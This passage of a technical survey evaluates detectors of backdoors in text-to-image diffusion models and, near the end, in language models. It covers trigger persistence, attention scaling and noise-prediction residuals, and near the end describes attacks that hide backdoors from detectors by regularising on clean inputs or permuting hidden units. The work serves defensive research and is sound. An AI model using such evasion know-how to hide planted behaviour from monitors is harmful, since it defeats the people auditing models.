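The triggers plausibly work only some of the time. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that Rickrolling's two triggers produced their targets only 50% and 67% of the time on captions from MS-COCO, the collection of everyday photographs that the retest also used. The success rate depends on the set-up, since Rickrolling was far more reliable in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but BadT2I still failed about a third of the time in that comparison.

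The clean prompts could also contribute. A detailed caption determines most of the scene, so adding a phrase at the end may change little and leave the clean images very similar. If the attacker's hidden prompt is vaguer than the caption it replaces, the triggered images may vary more.

Li, Xu and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they report the average similarities that UFID measured on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

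| Attack | Clean | Triggered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 0.817 | 0.945 | 0.128 |
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 0.799 | 0.931 | 0.132 |
| Rickrolling, added style | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.007 |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.009 |
| BadT2I, added patch | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.018 |
| BadT2I, black and white | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.016 |

UFID clearly separates triggered prompts from clean ones for the two attacks that replace the whole image. For the other attacks, the difference has the right sign but is tiny. With the threshold that Li, Xu and colleagues used, UFID caught 84% of the prompts that triggered the BadT2I patch but also rejected 60% of clean prompts.

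Their way of counting may explain why none of these differences is negative. They checked each triggered image for the intended change and counted it as benign if the change was missing. The April retest apparently counted every prompt with a trigger as triggered, even if the trigger failed.

The prompts also differed. Guan and colleagues used captions about faces or Pokémon. Li, Xu and colleagues used a language model to write 200 prompts for each attack, and the retest used MS-COCO captions. The retest does not list its UFID settings, such as the encoder or the phrases. A poor encoder is an unlikely explanation, because in the original paper a poor encoder also ruined the result for VillanDiffusion. The threshold cannot be the cause, because AUROC does not depend on one.

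In a fourth test, Chew and colleagues used UFID to block suspicious prompts and measured how often the attacks still succeeded on MS-COCO captions. For VillanDiffusion with the trigger "latte coffee", the success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Rickrolling's success rate, as measured by CLIP, stayed about the same, at 55% and 71% for the two triggers. When GPT-4o judged the images instead, UFID reduced Rickrolling's success rate, but only to 28% and 38%.

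Across all four tests, UFID reliably detects VillanDiffusion's fixed-image backdoor. Its results against Rickrolling vary with the prompts and the target, and there is no good evidence that image similarity alone detects BadT2I.

### Checking objects instead of whole images

A backdoor that replaces a dog with a cat may hardly affect the similarity of whole images, but the cat should keep appearing when the rest of the prompt changes. BlackMirror, a detector by Li, Xu and colleagues, checks for this persistence.

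Suppose the prompt is "a dog sleeps on a bed near the window" and the image shows a cat on a bed near a window. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the image. The bed and the window match, the cat is new and the dog is missing. BlackMirror then removes some of the matching objects from the prompt, generates new images and queries the vision-language model about whether each contains a cat. It averages the probability of "yes" over the images and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.999. It tests a missing object the same way, using the probability that the object is absent. Similar checks cover patches and styles.

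Without the perturbation, BlackMirror flagged 93% of clean prompts, because image generators often add things that nobody asked for. Testing whether the additions persisted reduced the false alarm rate to 15%, compared with 49% for UFID. BlackMirror also caught 95% of triggered prompts. A 15% false alarm rate is still far too high for a public service, and the defender has to know which kinds of change to look for. The method also assumes that removing the matching objects leaves the trigger intact.

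### Image-conditioned models

Some diffusion models take a picture as input, for example to fill in a missing area or to produce variations. *DADet*, by Yu, Ding and colleagues, describes a method that detects both triggers hidden in that picture and adversarial examples.

DADet keeps the input picture $x_c$ and changes the starting noise completely. It starts the denoising process several times from independent noise and stops each run early. At that point it uses the model's noise prediction to estimate the finished image:

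$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, x_c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ makes an early estimate useful because it magnifies differences in the predicted noise, by about five times at step 800 of 1,000 on the schedule that Yu and colleagues use. A trigger can therefore visibly change the estimate while $x_t$ still looks like noise.

The score is the product of two sums. The first adds up, over the runs, the mean squared difference over pixels between each estimate and the input picture. The second adds up the cosine similarities between the estimates. Suppose DADet makes three runs. If a clean picture gives differences of 0.3 and similarities of 0.8, its score is $0.9 \times 2.4 = 2.2$. If a triggered picture gives differences of 0.9 and similarities of 0.98, its score is $2.7 \times 2.94 = 7.9$.

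DADet sets its threshold using scores from 500 clean pictures. It removes the highest and lowest scores until the standard deviation is at most 0.5, then uses the highest remaining score. In the backdoor tests, the thresholds ranged from 1.1 to 2.6. Precision was at least 97% and recall at least 99% for three attacks, all with a fixed picture of a hat or a cat as the target. Each run needed two denoising steps, compared with 50 for a finished image, so DADet uses much less compute than UFID.

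Yu and colleagues assume full access to the model, although the calculation needs only the noise predictions. They also tested attackers who knew about DADet and tried to make the output resemble the input picture. This weakened the attack, as they expected. But they tested adversarial examples and did not train a backdoor with varied targets. Such a backdoor would make the estimates less similar, as it does for UFID, and if it changed only a small part of the picture, it would also reduce the difference from the input.

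### Breaking the trigger

UFID works only if the trigger survives the perturbation. Other defenders try to destroy the trigger instead of measuring the response. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) randomly altered prompts before they reached the text encoder. The changes included synonyms ("beautiful automobile" for "beautiful car"), partial translation ("white gato") and small misspellings ("beautful car"). They also replaced non-Latin characters with the Latin letters they resemble, which removes Rickrolling's triggers.

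These changes reduced the success rate from 100% to 0% for Rickrolling and for Textual Inversion, a form of the Personalization attack. For VillanDiffusion, the rate fell from 99% to 28% with one trigger and from 100% to 30% with another. The difference probably comes from where the backdoor is. Rickrolling and Textual Inversion change the text embedding of the trigger but not those of similar phrases, so a synonym does not activate the backdoor. VillanDiffusion changes the denoising network, which may respond to similar phrases as it does to the trigger.

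EvilEdit also changes the denoising network, and replacing the trigger with a synonym can fail to stop it. In one example from Chew and colleagues, the trigger "beautiful cat" produced a zebra, and so did "pretty neko". Their later defence, PEPPER, therefore uses a language model to find a phrase with a different meaning but a similar appearance, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". It also adds minor details, because many backdoors work less well in long prompts. EvilEdit succeeded every time on prompts like "a photo of" followed by the trigger, but at most 5% of the time on MS-COCO captions. If it also rarely worked in the April retest, that would help explain UFID's near-chance result against it, since a backdoor that does not activate has no effect on the images for UFID to detect.

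On MS-COCO captions, PEPPER reduced the success rates of Rickrolling and Textual Inversion to 0%, but VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" trigger still succeeded 81% of the time, as measured by CLIP. The rewriting also made the generated images less like real ones, with the Fréchet Inception Distance rising from about 23 to 32 for Rickrolling. It may also change harmless requests, so that a user who asks for a latte gets a picture of a different drink.

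Rewriting the prompt does not reveal whether anyone tried to use a trigger. A defender could compare images generated from the original and rewritten prompts for unexpected changes, but would have to distinguish changes caused by breaking a trigger from those caused by ordinary rewording. Chew and colleagues instead ran UFID on the rewritten prompts. The combination reduced the success rate of "latte coffee" to 9% as measured by CLIP and 0% as measured by GPT-4o, and kept Rickrolling at 0%.

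## Measuring responses inside the diffusion model

A defender with white-box access can perturb the cross-attention layers and measure the response there after a few denoising steps, without waiting for finished images. The measurement can detect effects that barely change the image as a whole, such as a patch in one corner.

### Scaling the attention scores

SET, the detector that Li and colleagues present in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

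$$R^{\lambda} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

A factor of 1 leaves the layer unchanged. A smaller factor evens out the weights, and a larger one concentrates them on the token that matches best. In the earlier example, "red" and "boat" had scores of 0 and 2 and weights of 0.12 and 0.88. A factor of 0.2 changes the weights to 0.40 and 0.60, while a factor of 7 gives "boat" almost all the weight.

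For each prompt, SET runs the first five denoising steps without scaling and records the cross-attention outputs. It then applies factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 and records the outputs again. The response difference is the mean squared change in the output:

$$\delta_{t,\ell,\lambda} = \mathrm{MSE}\!\left(R^{\lambda}_{t,\ell},\, R_{t,\ell}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the denoising step and $\ell$ the layer. Li and colleagues use only the layers with a resolution of 16×16 in the parts of the U-Net that shrink and then enlarge the image features. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has five such layers, so each prompt gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 numbers. If every factor needs its own run, the test takes 30 denoising steps, compared with 50 for a typical finished image.

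SET also scales the scores in the self-attention layers, where positions in the image exchange information. It records nothing there, but the scaling changes the image features that reach the cross-attention layers.

### Learning a region of clean responses

UFID treats a small response as suspicious. For the responses SET measures, a trigger makes them larger in some attacks and smaller in others, so SET learns where the responses to clean prompts fall and flags any prompt whose response is too far from them in any direction.

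The defender collects the 125 numbers for each of 1,000 clean prompts. SET subtracts the clean mean from each number and divides by the clean standard deviation. A small neural network, the encoder, then condenses the result into a shorter vector $z$. To fix a centre $c$, SET averages the clean vectors, drops the few that lie farthest away and averages the rest. It then trains the encoder and a radius $\rho$ together:

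$$\min_{\theta,\,\rho}\ \rho^2 + \frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\!\left(0,\ \|z_i - c\|^2 - \rho^2\right)$$

The first term keeps the region small, and the second penalises clean prompts outside it. With the encoder held fixed, a small increase in $\rho^2$ raises the first term by that amount and lowers the second by $1/(\nu N)$ of it for every prompt outside. The two changes balance when $\nu N$ prompts lie outside. If $\nu$ were 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 training prompts would lie outside the region, so $\nu$ roughly sets the false alarm rate.

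SET scores a new prompt by its squared distance from the centre and flags the prompt if the score exceeds $\rho^2$. The defender needs no triggered prompts for any of this.

### Why the shift grows as the square of the scaling

Li and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes what happens when $\lambda$ is close to 1. Take one position in the image, with scores $s_i$, attention weights $p_i$ and values $v_i$ for the tokens. Differentiating the softmax shows how each weight changes with $\lambda$:

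$$\frac{dp_i}{d\lambda} = p_i\,(s_i - \bar s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_j p_j s_j$$

Tokens with above-average scores gain weight and the others lose it. The values do not depend on $\lambda$, so the output changes at the rate

$$G = \sum_i p_i\,(s_i - \bar s)\,v_i$$

when $\lambda = 1$. This is the covariance between scores and values, with each token weighted by its attention. Close to 1, the output is therefore about $R + (\lambda - 1)G$. Subtracting $R$, squaring and averaging over all $N$ entries of the output gives a shift of about $(\lambda-1)^2\|G\|^2/N$. Averaging again over a class of prompts, either clean or triggered, gives the theorem's main formula:

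$$\bar D_c(\lambda) = \Gamma_c\,(\lambda - 1)^2 + \text{smaller terms}, \qquad \Gamma_c = \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\|G\|^2}{N}\right]$$

If $\Gamma$ differs between clean and triggered prompts, their average shifts also differ for every $\lambda \neq 1$ close enough to 1.

With only two tokens, the formula becomes easy to read. Call the scores $a$ and $b$. Then $a - \bar s = p_2(a-b)$ and $b - \bar s = -p_1(a-b)$, which gives

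$$G = p_1p_2\,(a-b)\,(v_1-v_2)$$

Scaling has little effect if the two scores are equal, one token already has nearly all the weight, or both tokens have the same value. A backdoor could change any of these quantities in either direction, so the theorem does not determine the sign of the difference.

### What the theorem leaves open

Li and colleagues state as a condition of the theorem that $\Gamma$ differs between clean and triggered prompts. They do not derive this difference from anything about backdoors.

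The condition is also easy to satisfy for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Even in a clean model, prompts about cats and prompts about cars would almost certainly have slightly different values of $\Gamma$. This could matter in the paper's EvilEdit test, where every triggered prompt mentioned a cat and the clean prompts were a random sample.

A real difference in average shift may still be useless for judging a single prompt. Suppose the shifts follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred on 1.0 for clean prompts and 1.1 for triggered ones. The condition holds, but the AUROC is only 56%.

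The formula also applies only near $\lambda = 1$, and SET's factors are far from 1. In the "red" and "boat" example, giving the tokens values of 0 and 1 makes the output equal to the weight on "boat". Then $G = 0.12 \times 0.88 \times 2 = 0.21$, and the theorem's approximation is $0.044(\lambda-1)^2$.

| Factor $\lambda$ | Output | Actual squared shift | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.028 |
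| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 16 |

At a factor of 7, the approximation is more than 100 times too large. The output cannot exceed 1, so once "boat" has all the weight, further scaling changes nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion may not be accurate this far from 1 and describe the large factors as a practical way to strengthen the effect.

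SET could work even in cases the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose that at another position the scores differ by 1.15 instead of 2, with the same values. $\Gamma$ is still 0.044, so the theorem doesn't imply any difference between the two positions. But the squared shift at the second position is 0.041 at a factor of 0.2, half that of the first, and 0.058 at a factor of 20, four times that of the first. The shift at small factors depends on how far the output is from a plain average of the tokens, and the shift at large factors depends on how much weight the runner-up tokens hold. This may be why Li and colleagues got better results with factors on both sides of 1.

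The derivation also assumes that the scores stay fixed, which is true only in the first layer that SET scales. Scaling changes that layer's output, which changes the image features and therefore the scores in later layers and steps.

### SET's results and their instability

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, SET had an average AUROC of 95.1% over five attacks, compared with 86.0% for the next best detector. Its AUROC was above 99% against Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, and lower against EvilEdit and IBA. Its average accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy can be much lower than AUROC because it also depends on the learned radius.

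Li and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. The number of clean training prompts had a startling effect:

| Clean prompts | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 37.8% | 54.9% |
| 800 | 61.8% | 63.7% |
| 1,000 | 95.1% | 84.8% |
| 1,200 | 44.5% | 62.1% |
| 1,500 | 70.1% | 74.7% |

Their explanation is that too few prompts do not cover the range of clean behaviour, while too many enlarge the clean region. The second claim does not fit the AUROC figures well. Enlarging the radius around a fixed encoder only moves the threshold, which does not affect AUROC. If more prompts made the detector worse, 1,500 prompts should not have beaten 1,200.

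The swings are too large to be explained by random variation in the test prompts. With 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts, the standard error of an AUROC near 50% is about 1.8 percentage points, and averaging over several attacks reduces it further.

The encoder's training is a more likely cause. An encoder that sent every prompt to the centre would reduce the training loss to zero and detect nothing. Training only on clean prompts pushes the encoder toward this, because discarding whatever varies between prompts lowers the loss. Whether the signs of a trigger survive could depend on the starting weights or on the particular prompts. Li and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the table cannot show whether differences come from the number of prompts or from chance. Training SET twenty times on different samples of 1,000 prompts would show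 which.

Detection was just as sensitive to the other settings. Across all 18 alternatives, the best AUROC was 77.6%, from using only factors above 1, and ten alternatives scored below 50%. SET fell to 33.8% without self-attention scaling, so scaling the cross-attention scores, the only operation in the theorem, was not enough to detect the attacks. Using all the attention layers gave 64.7%. Setting the denoising step to 1, 3, 7 and 9 gave 14.3%, 42.0%, 68.3% and 30.8%, respectively.

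One of the failures, at 45.7%, came from multiplying the weights by $\lambda$ after the softmax instead of multiplying the scores before it. This changes the output from $R$ to $\lambda R$, so the recorded shift in that layer is $(\lambda-1)^2$ times the mean square of $R$, and all five factors carry the same information.

A defender following SET's threat model has no triggered prompts, so they could not discover that SET works with 1,000 clean prompts but not with 1,200. The default setting has the same scores in the ablation as in the main comparison, which suggests that Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same attacks they report results on. The 95.1% is therefore better read as SET's performance with well-chosen settings than as what a defender should expect on an unfamiliar model.

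### Masking one word at a time

Zhai, Li and colleagues introduced the detector NaviT2I in 2025 in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*. It perturbs the prompt instead, but still measures the response inside the network.

They began by masking single words in four backdoored models and recording how the share of strongly active neurons changed. Masking part of a trigger changed this share much more than masking an ordinary word, especially in the first denoising steps. When a prompt contained a trigger, masking its ordinary words had almost no effect in the Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion models, as UFID requires. It still had an effect in the BadT2I and EvilEdit models, which helps explain why UFID does poorly against those attacks.

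NaviT2I replaces each word in turn with a padding token, skipping very common words such as "the". (It works with tokens, so a rare word may take several turns.) For each masked version it runs only the first denoising step, always from the same starting noise. It then averages the absolute change in activity within each layer and adds up the layers. Call this total $\delta(c, c_k)$, where $c$ is the prompt and $c_k$ the prompt with token $k$ masked. Some words naturally matter more than others, so NaviT2I divides by the distance that masking moves the text embedding:

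$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c, c_k)}{\|T(c) - T(c_k)\|}$$

The prompt's score is the largest $V_k$ divided by the mean of the values below the 75th percentile. If a clean prompt has values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the three lowest are below the 75th percentile and average 0.97, so the score is 1.2. Adding a trigger with a value of 3.6 changes that mean to 1.0 and raises the score to 3.6.

NaviT2I flags a prompt whose score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for clean prompts. If clean scores followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 11.5% of clean prompts, a high false-positive rate for a public service.

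### Why the first step may be enough

Zhai and colleagues support their use of the first step with a theorem. For a perfectly trained model and a finite set of images, they show that changing the prompt changes the noise prediction by at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise left and $\alpha$ keeps every image's probability away from 0 and 1. Early on there is a lot of noise, and the bound allows the prompt a large effect. As the noise disappears, so does the effect.

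This is because such a model's best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of the training images, with more weight on those that suit the prompt and are close to the current noisy image. Suppose there are only two training images, each a single pixel, with values of 0 and 1, and the current noisy value is 0.8. The second image has a 90% chance under one prompt and a 10% chance under another. When the noise level $\sigma_t$ is 2, the two prompts lead to guesses of 0.91 and 0.11. When $\sigma_t = 0.2$, the guesses are 0.9999 and 0.995, because closeness now outweighs the prompt.

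Zhai and colleagues found support for this by switching between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through a 50-step generation. The image followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer of the steps.

But the theorem applies to words in general and does not show that a trigger has more effect than any other word. It is also an upper bound, so it limits how large the prompt's late effects can be without guaranteeing large early ones.

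### How well NaviT2I works

Across eight versions of five attacks, NaviT2I averaged an AUROC of 96.3% and an accuracy of 89.3%. The best of the older detectors averaged 78.0% and 67.6%. An MS-COCO caption has about six words to mask, so the test takes about seven denoising steps. On the same graphics card, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt and UFID took 33.

Longer triggers were somewhat harder to detect. Against BadT2I, the AUROC was 97.0% for a one-token trigger and 89.7% for the sentence "I like this photo." Masking one word of a sentence presumably removes less of the trigger's effect.

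Other groups found lower averages for NaviT2I. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it scored above 99% against Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, but lower scores against EvilEdit and IBA reduced its average to 85.0%. *Backdoor Sentinel* tested it against a Personalization attack that used a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth. NaviT2I reached an AUROC of 65.8%, compared with 99.8% against a different version of Personalization in its own paper. Wang and colleagues found that the DreamBooth backdoor mainly disturbed the middle and later steps, which a detector that stops after the first step can't measure.

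The results on newer models also depend on the attack. Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I against Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. The AUROC was 99.9% when the backdoor triggered a hidden prompt and 82.8% when it added a style. Against BadT2I on the related Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Wang and colleagues measured 50.5%, about chance. Rickrolling alters the text encoder, while BadT2I alters the denoising network, so NaviT2I may work on these models only when the backdoor has already changed the text embedding.

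### Comparing noise predictions at adjacent steps

The detector in *Backdoor Sentinel*, called TNC-Detect, is passive. It applies no test input and uses the noise predictions that the model makes anyway while generating an image. At each step it computes the mean squared difference between adjacent predictions:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t = \mathrm{MSE}\!\left(\hat\epsilon_t,\ \hat\epsilon_{t-1}\right)$$

This quantity follows a steady course for clean prompts. Wang and colleagues found that it spikes at certain steps when the prompt contains a trigger, and they attribute the spikes to the model leaving its normal path to reach the attacker's target.

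The auditor computes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the difference at each step, using 500 clean prompts. TNC-Detect flags a prompt if the difference exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any step in the first 60% of denoising.

A fixed multiple of three standard deviations would cause too many false alarms, because each step is another chance to cross the threshold. If the differences followed independent bell curves, 30 checks would flag about 4% of clean prompts. A sampler with 500 steps would need 300 checks and would flag 33%. A fixed multiple of six would avoid this but miss anomalies in the early steps, where $\sigma_t$ is large. TNC-Detect therefore varies the multiple:

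$$k_t = 2.5 + 3.5\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}$$

The multiple of $\sigma_t$ is 2.5 where clean prompts vary most and 6 where they vary least. If $\sigma_t$ falls from 0.010 to 0.002 over the monitored steps, the threshold starts 0.025 above the clean mean and ends 0.012 above it. With a fixed multiple of 6, the threshold would start 0.060 above the mean.

Over five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, TNC-Detect averaged an AUROC of 90.8% and an accuracy of 86.1%. NaviT2I averaged 84.4% and 75.1% in the same test. TNC-Detect did better against both kinds of BadT2I trigger, and its AUROC against the DreamBooth backdoor was 81.3%. The papers on TNC-Detect and SET do not compare the two detectors.

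TNC-Detect's average AUROC was 85.6% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 82.5% on the larger SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium does not predict noise directly, so Wang and colleagues compared adjacent latents instead and reached 87.6% over two attacks. Accuracy against one BadT2I trigger stayed between 93% and 97% as the number of sampling steps varied from 20 to 500.

The paper reports that detection takes 8.3 denoising steps per prompt. That figure can only describe how soon the detector raises an alarm, because it must check the whole window, about 30 of 50 steps, before passing a clean prompt. For a service that would generate the image anyway, the extra computation is still close to zero.

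### A state equation for attention

In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a different group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also follows the denoising process without perturbing it. They track the attention maps, especially the map for the end-of-text token, which the text encoder places after the last word and which summarises the whole prompt.

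In clean prompts, this map changes faster than the average map in the first few steps. The group's interpretation is that attention moves from the summary to the individual words. With a trigger, the map changes more slowly. The simpler of their two detectors, DAA-I, measures the change in each map $M_i$ between steps and subtracts the average of the other tokens from the end-of-text token's change:

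$$\sum_t \left( \|M_L^{t+1} - M_L^{t}\|_F \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i<L}\|M_i^{t+1} - M_i^{t}\|_F \right)$$

Here $L$ is the position of the end-of-text token, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. If that token's map changes by 0.020 at one step while the other tokens' maps change by an average of 0.015, the step adds 0.005 to the score. If it changes by only 0.011, the step subtracts 0.004. DAA-I flags inputs with low total scores.

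The second detector, DAA-S, treats the maps as connected points in a network. Each token has a state $x_i$, a single number, and the states evolve according to

$$\dot X = FX + cAX$$

The matrix $A$ contains the similarities between the attention maps at each step and pulls the states of similar tokens together. The matrix $F$ makes every state decay towards zero. Wang and colleagues set the decay rate to 10 for the end-of-text token and 1 for all the others, with $c = 1$. They solve the equation numerically and compute the same kind of score from the states.

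They also prove that the system is stable, using the sum of squared states as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall until the system comes to rest:

$$\frac{d}{dt}X^\top X = 2X^\top F X + 2c\,X^\top A X < 0$$

The first term is negative because every decay rate is positive. With symmetric similarities $W_{ij}$, the second term equals $-c\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2$, which cannot be positive. The proof shows that the calculation will not diverge, but it holds for any attention maps, clean or triggered, so it provides no evidence about backdoors.

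DAA-S averaged an AUROC of 87.7% over five attacks, and DAA-I averaged 86.2%, so the state equation improved AUROC only slightly. It improved the F1 score more, from 74.6% to 79.5%. F1 combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are real. DAA-S used six denoising steps and took 0.41 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.32 for DAA-I.

Choosing the steps and threshold required triggered prompts. The group built six backdoored models for each attack, used four to tune the detectors and tested on the other two. On the tuning data, DAA-S starting at step 2 had an F1 score of 79.0% with a span of 5 but 0.1% with a span of 6. A defender without triggered prompts would have no warning that the choice of steps mattered this much.

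DAA-S averaged a similar 86.0% in Li and colleagues' retest, but its score rose from 61.3% to 97.3% against BadT2I and fell from 99.5% to 82.0% against VillanDiffusion. The first test used BadT2I backdoors that swap objects and excluded prompts whose triggers had failed. A detector's score against a named attack may therefore be weak evidence of how well it detects a different version of the same attack.

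### The closest match to an observer's residual

None of these papers compares its detector with an observer, so the comparison here is an interpretation. TNC-Detect is the closest to an observer. An observer uses a model to predict the next output, and TNC-Detect in effect uses the last noise prediction to forecast the next one. It then measures the forecast error and compares it with the usual error for a clean prompt at that step. Like an observer's residual, the result stays small in normal operation and can trigger an alarm at any step.

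The main difference is that an observer also receives the input. In the healthy one-state plant, raising the input from 0 to 1 makes adjacent outputs differ by 1, but the observer's residual stays at zero. TNC-Detect doesn't correct for the input in this way, since it uses the same clean mean for every prompt and setting.

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem with the guidance scale, which amplifies the effect of the text. Detection became much worse when they recorded the clean baseline at a scale of 7.5 but generated images at other scales. If the text-dependent part of the prediction dominates, raising the scale from 7.5 to 10 multiplies the squared differences by about 1.8, even with no trigger present. They solve this by recording a separate baseline for each scale, much as an aircraft's monitor uses different limits at different altitudes. This works for a single known setting,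 but it is impossible to record a baseline for every prompt.

Dynamic Attention Analysis is closer in form to control engineering, with a state equation and a stability proof. An observer's equation describes a healthy plant, and the observer uses the measured output to keep correcting its estimate. DAA-S instead uses tuned decay rates and similarities taken from the run being tested. It has no separate measurement to compare with its state, and none of the quantities it calculates is zero for a healthy model.

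SET and NaviT2I are closer to active fault diagnosis, because both apply a test input. NaviT2I's $V_k$ resembles a gain, the response per unit of input, which engineers can measure to detect a worn actuator. SET subtracts the unscaled response from the scaled one, but both responses come from the same suspect model, so the difference measures sensitivity and is not zero even for a clean prompt.

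## What stands in for the nominal model

No published work appears to use an observer or a residual generator to detect backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) comes closest. It uses a residual between two language models but does not draw on control theory. The pairings in this table are therefore an interpretation.

| Part | Observer-based fault detection | Backdoor detection in a diffusion model | Match |
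|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | A motor or power grid | The suspect model | Good |
| Known input | The command sent to the plant | The prompt and starting noise | Partial |
| Measured output | Sensor readings | Images, noise predictions or attention outputs | Good |
| Nominal model | A trusted model of the healthy plant, given the same input | Statistics of clean prompts run through the suspect model | Poor |
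| Residual | The reading minus the prediction | The distance of a response from its usual range | Partial |
| Threshold | Based on the size of the noise | Based on the spread of clean scores | Good |
| Fault | A change in the plant | Planted behaviour that needs a trigger | Poor |
| Test input | A signal added to the command | A changed prompt, changed noise or scaled attention scores | Good |

Both kinds of monitor set their thresholds from healthy behaviour, but a backdoor detector has only a sample of clean prompts for this. With a badly placed threshold, a detector can be inaccurate even if its score separates clean and triggered inputs well. Against IBA, the detector SET from Li and colleagues had an AUROC of 92.9% but an accuracy of only 64.9%.

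The known input in observer-based fault detection corresponds only partly to the network's input image. An observer takes its input as given and removes the input's effect from the residual, but a trigger is part of the input. An exact model of a backdoored network would correctly predict the network's output on a triggered image and give a residual of zero, so the reference has to be a model without the backdoor.

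### What a trusted copy would add

An observer predicts how a healthy plant would respond to the input the real plant actually receives. The backdoor detectors described so far only check whether a response falls within the suspect model's usual range for clean prompts, without predicting the healthy response to the particular input. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) takes the same approach with models that process both images and text. Its detector measures how similar the hidden states are from one layer to the next and flags inputs whose pattern of similarity differs from that of clean inputs.

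The weakness of this approach is that responses also vary between clean prompts. Suppose clean prompts have an average response of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a trigger raises the response to one prompt from 0.6 to 1.2. The new value is only 0.8 standard deviations above the average, so the detector passes it. A trusted copy of the model would respond to the same prompt with about 0.6. If the difference between the two models' responses to clean prompts has a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap of 0.6 is 12 standard deviations.

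In a diffusion model, a defender with a trusted copy could compare the noise predictions at every step:

$$r_t = \epsilon_{\text{suspect}}(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{trusted}}(x_t, t, c)$$

Both networks receive the prompt $c$ and the suspect's current latent $x_t$, so the trusted copy cannot drift towards a different image. The parity equation for the one-state plant similarly predicts each output from the last measured one. The trusted copy would also need its own text encoder. If the two networks shared an encoder with a Rickrolling backdoor, the trigger would change both predictions, and its effect would largely cancel when they were compared.

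Li and colleagues had a trusted copy available, because they planted their backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose original weights are public, but none of the detectors they compared uses those weights. Someone who wants only the original model can download it from its developer and doesn't need a detector. People download modified versions for their fine-tuning, so the residual between a modified version and the original contains the legitimate changes as well as any backdoor. Comparing the two also assumes that the original is clean. If its developer planted the backdoor, both copies have it and the residual stays near zero.

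Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show that legitimate fine-tuning can look like a backdoor. They planted backdoors in a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and compared each backdoored model with the original. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model with no backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods looks for words that the fine-tuned weights have learned to respond to. For some backdoors, it ranked the trigger first or second, but it did the same in the control model.

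Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested two attacks on these comparisons, and no single method withstood both. The first targeted methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text. It penalised the model during training for departing from the original on clean inputs, and the words that revealed the backdoor then fell far down the rankings. The best weight comparison was mostly unaffected and placed such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The second attack hid the backdoor from the weight comparisons by reordering the network's hidden units, which does not change what the network computes. The same problem arises in control engineering, where different matrices can describe plants with identical inputs and outputs.

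Haselhorst and colleagues reduce the legitimate differences by adapting the reference to the suspect. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match the suspect's. They then score each new prompt $x$ by adding up the remaining differences over the layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left\| h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

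The ordinary prompts do not set off the hidden behaviour, so the reference model cannot learn it. This method is closer to an observer than any of the diffusion-model detectors are, because both models receive the same prompt and its ordinary effects mostly cancel. Unlike an observer, which corrects its estimate while it runs, the reference model is corrected only during training.

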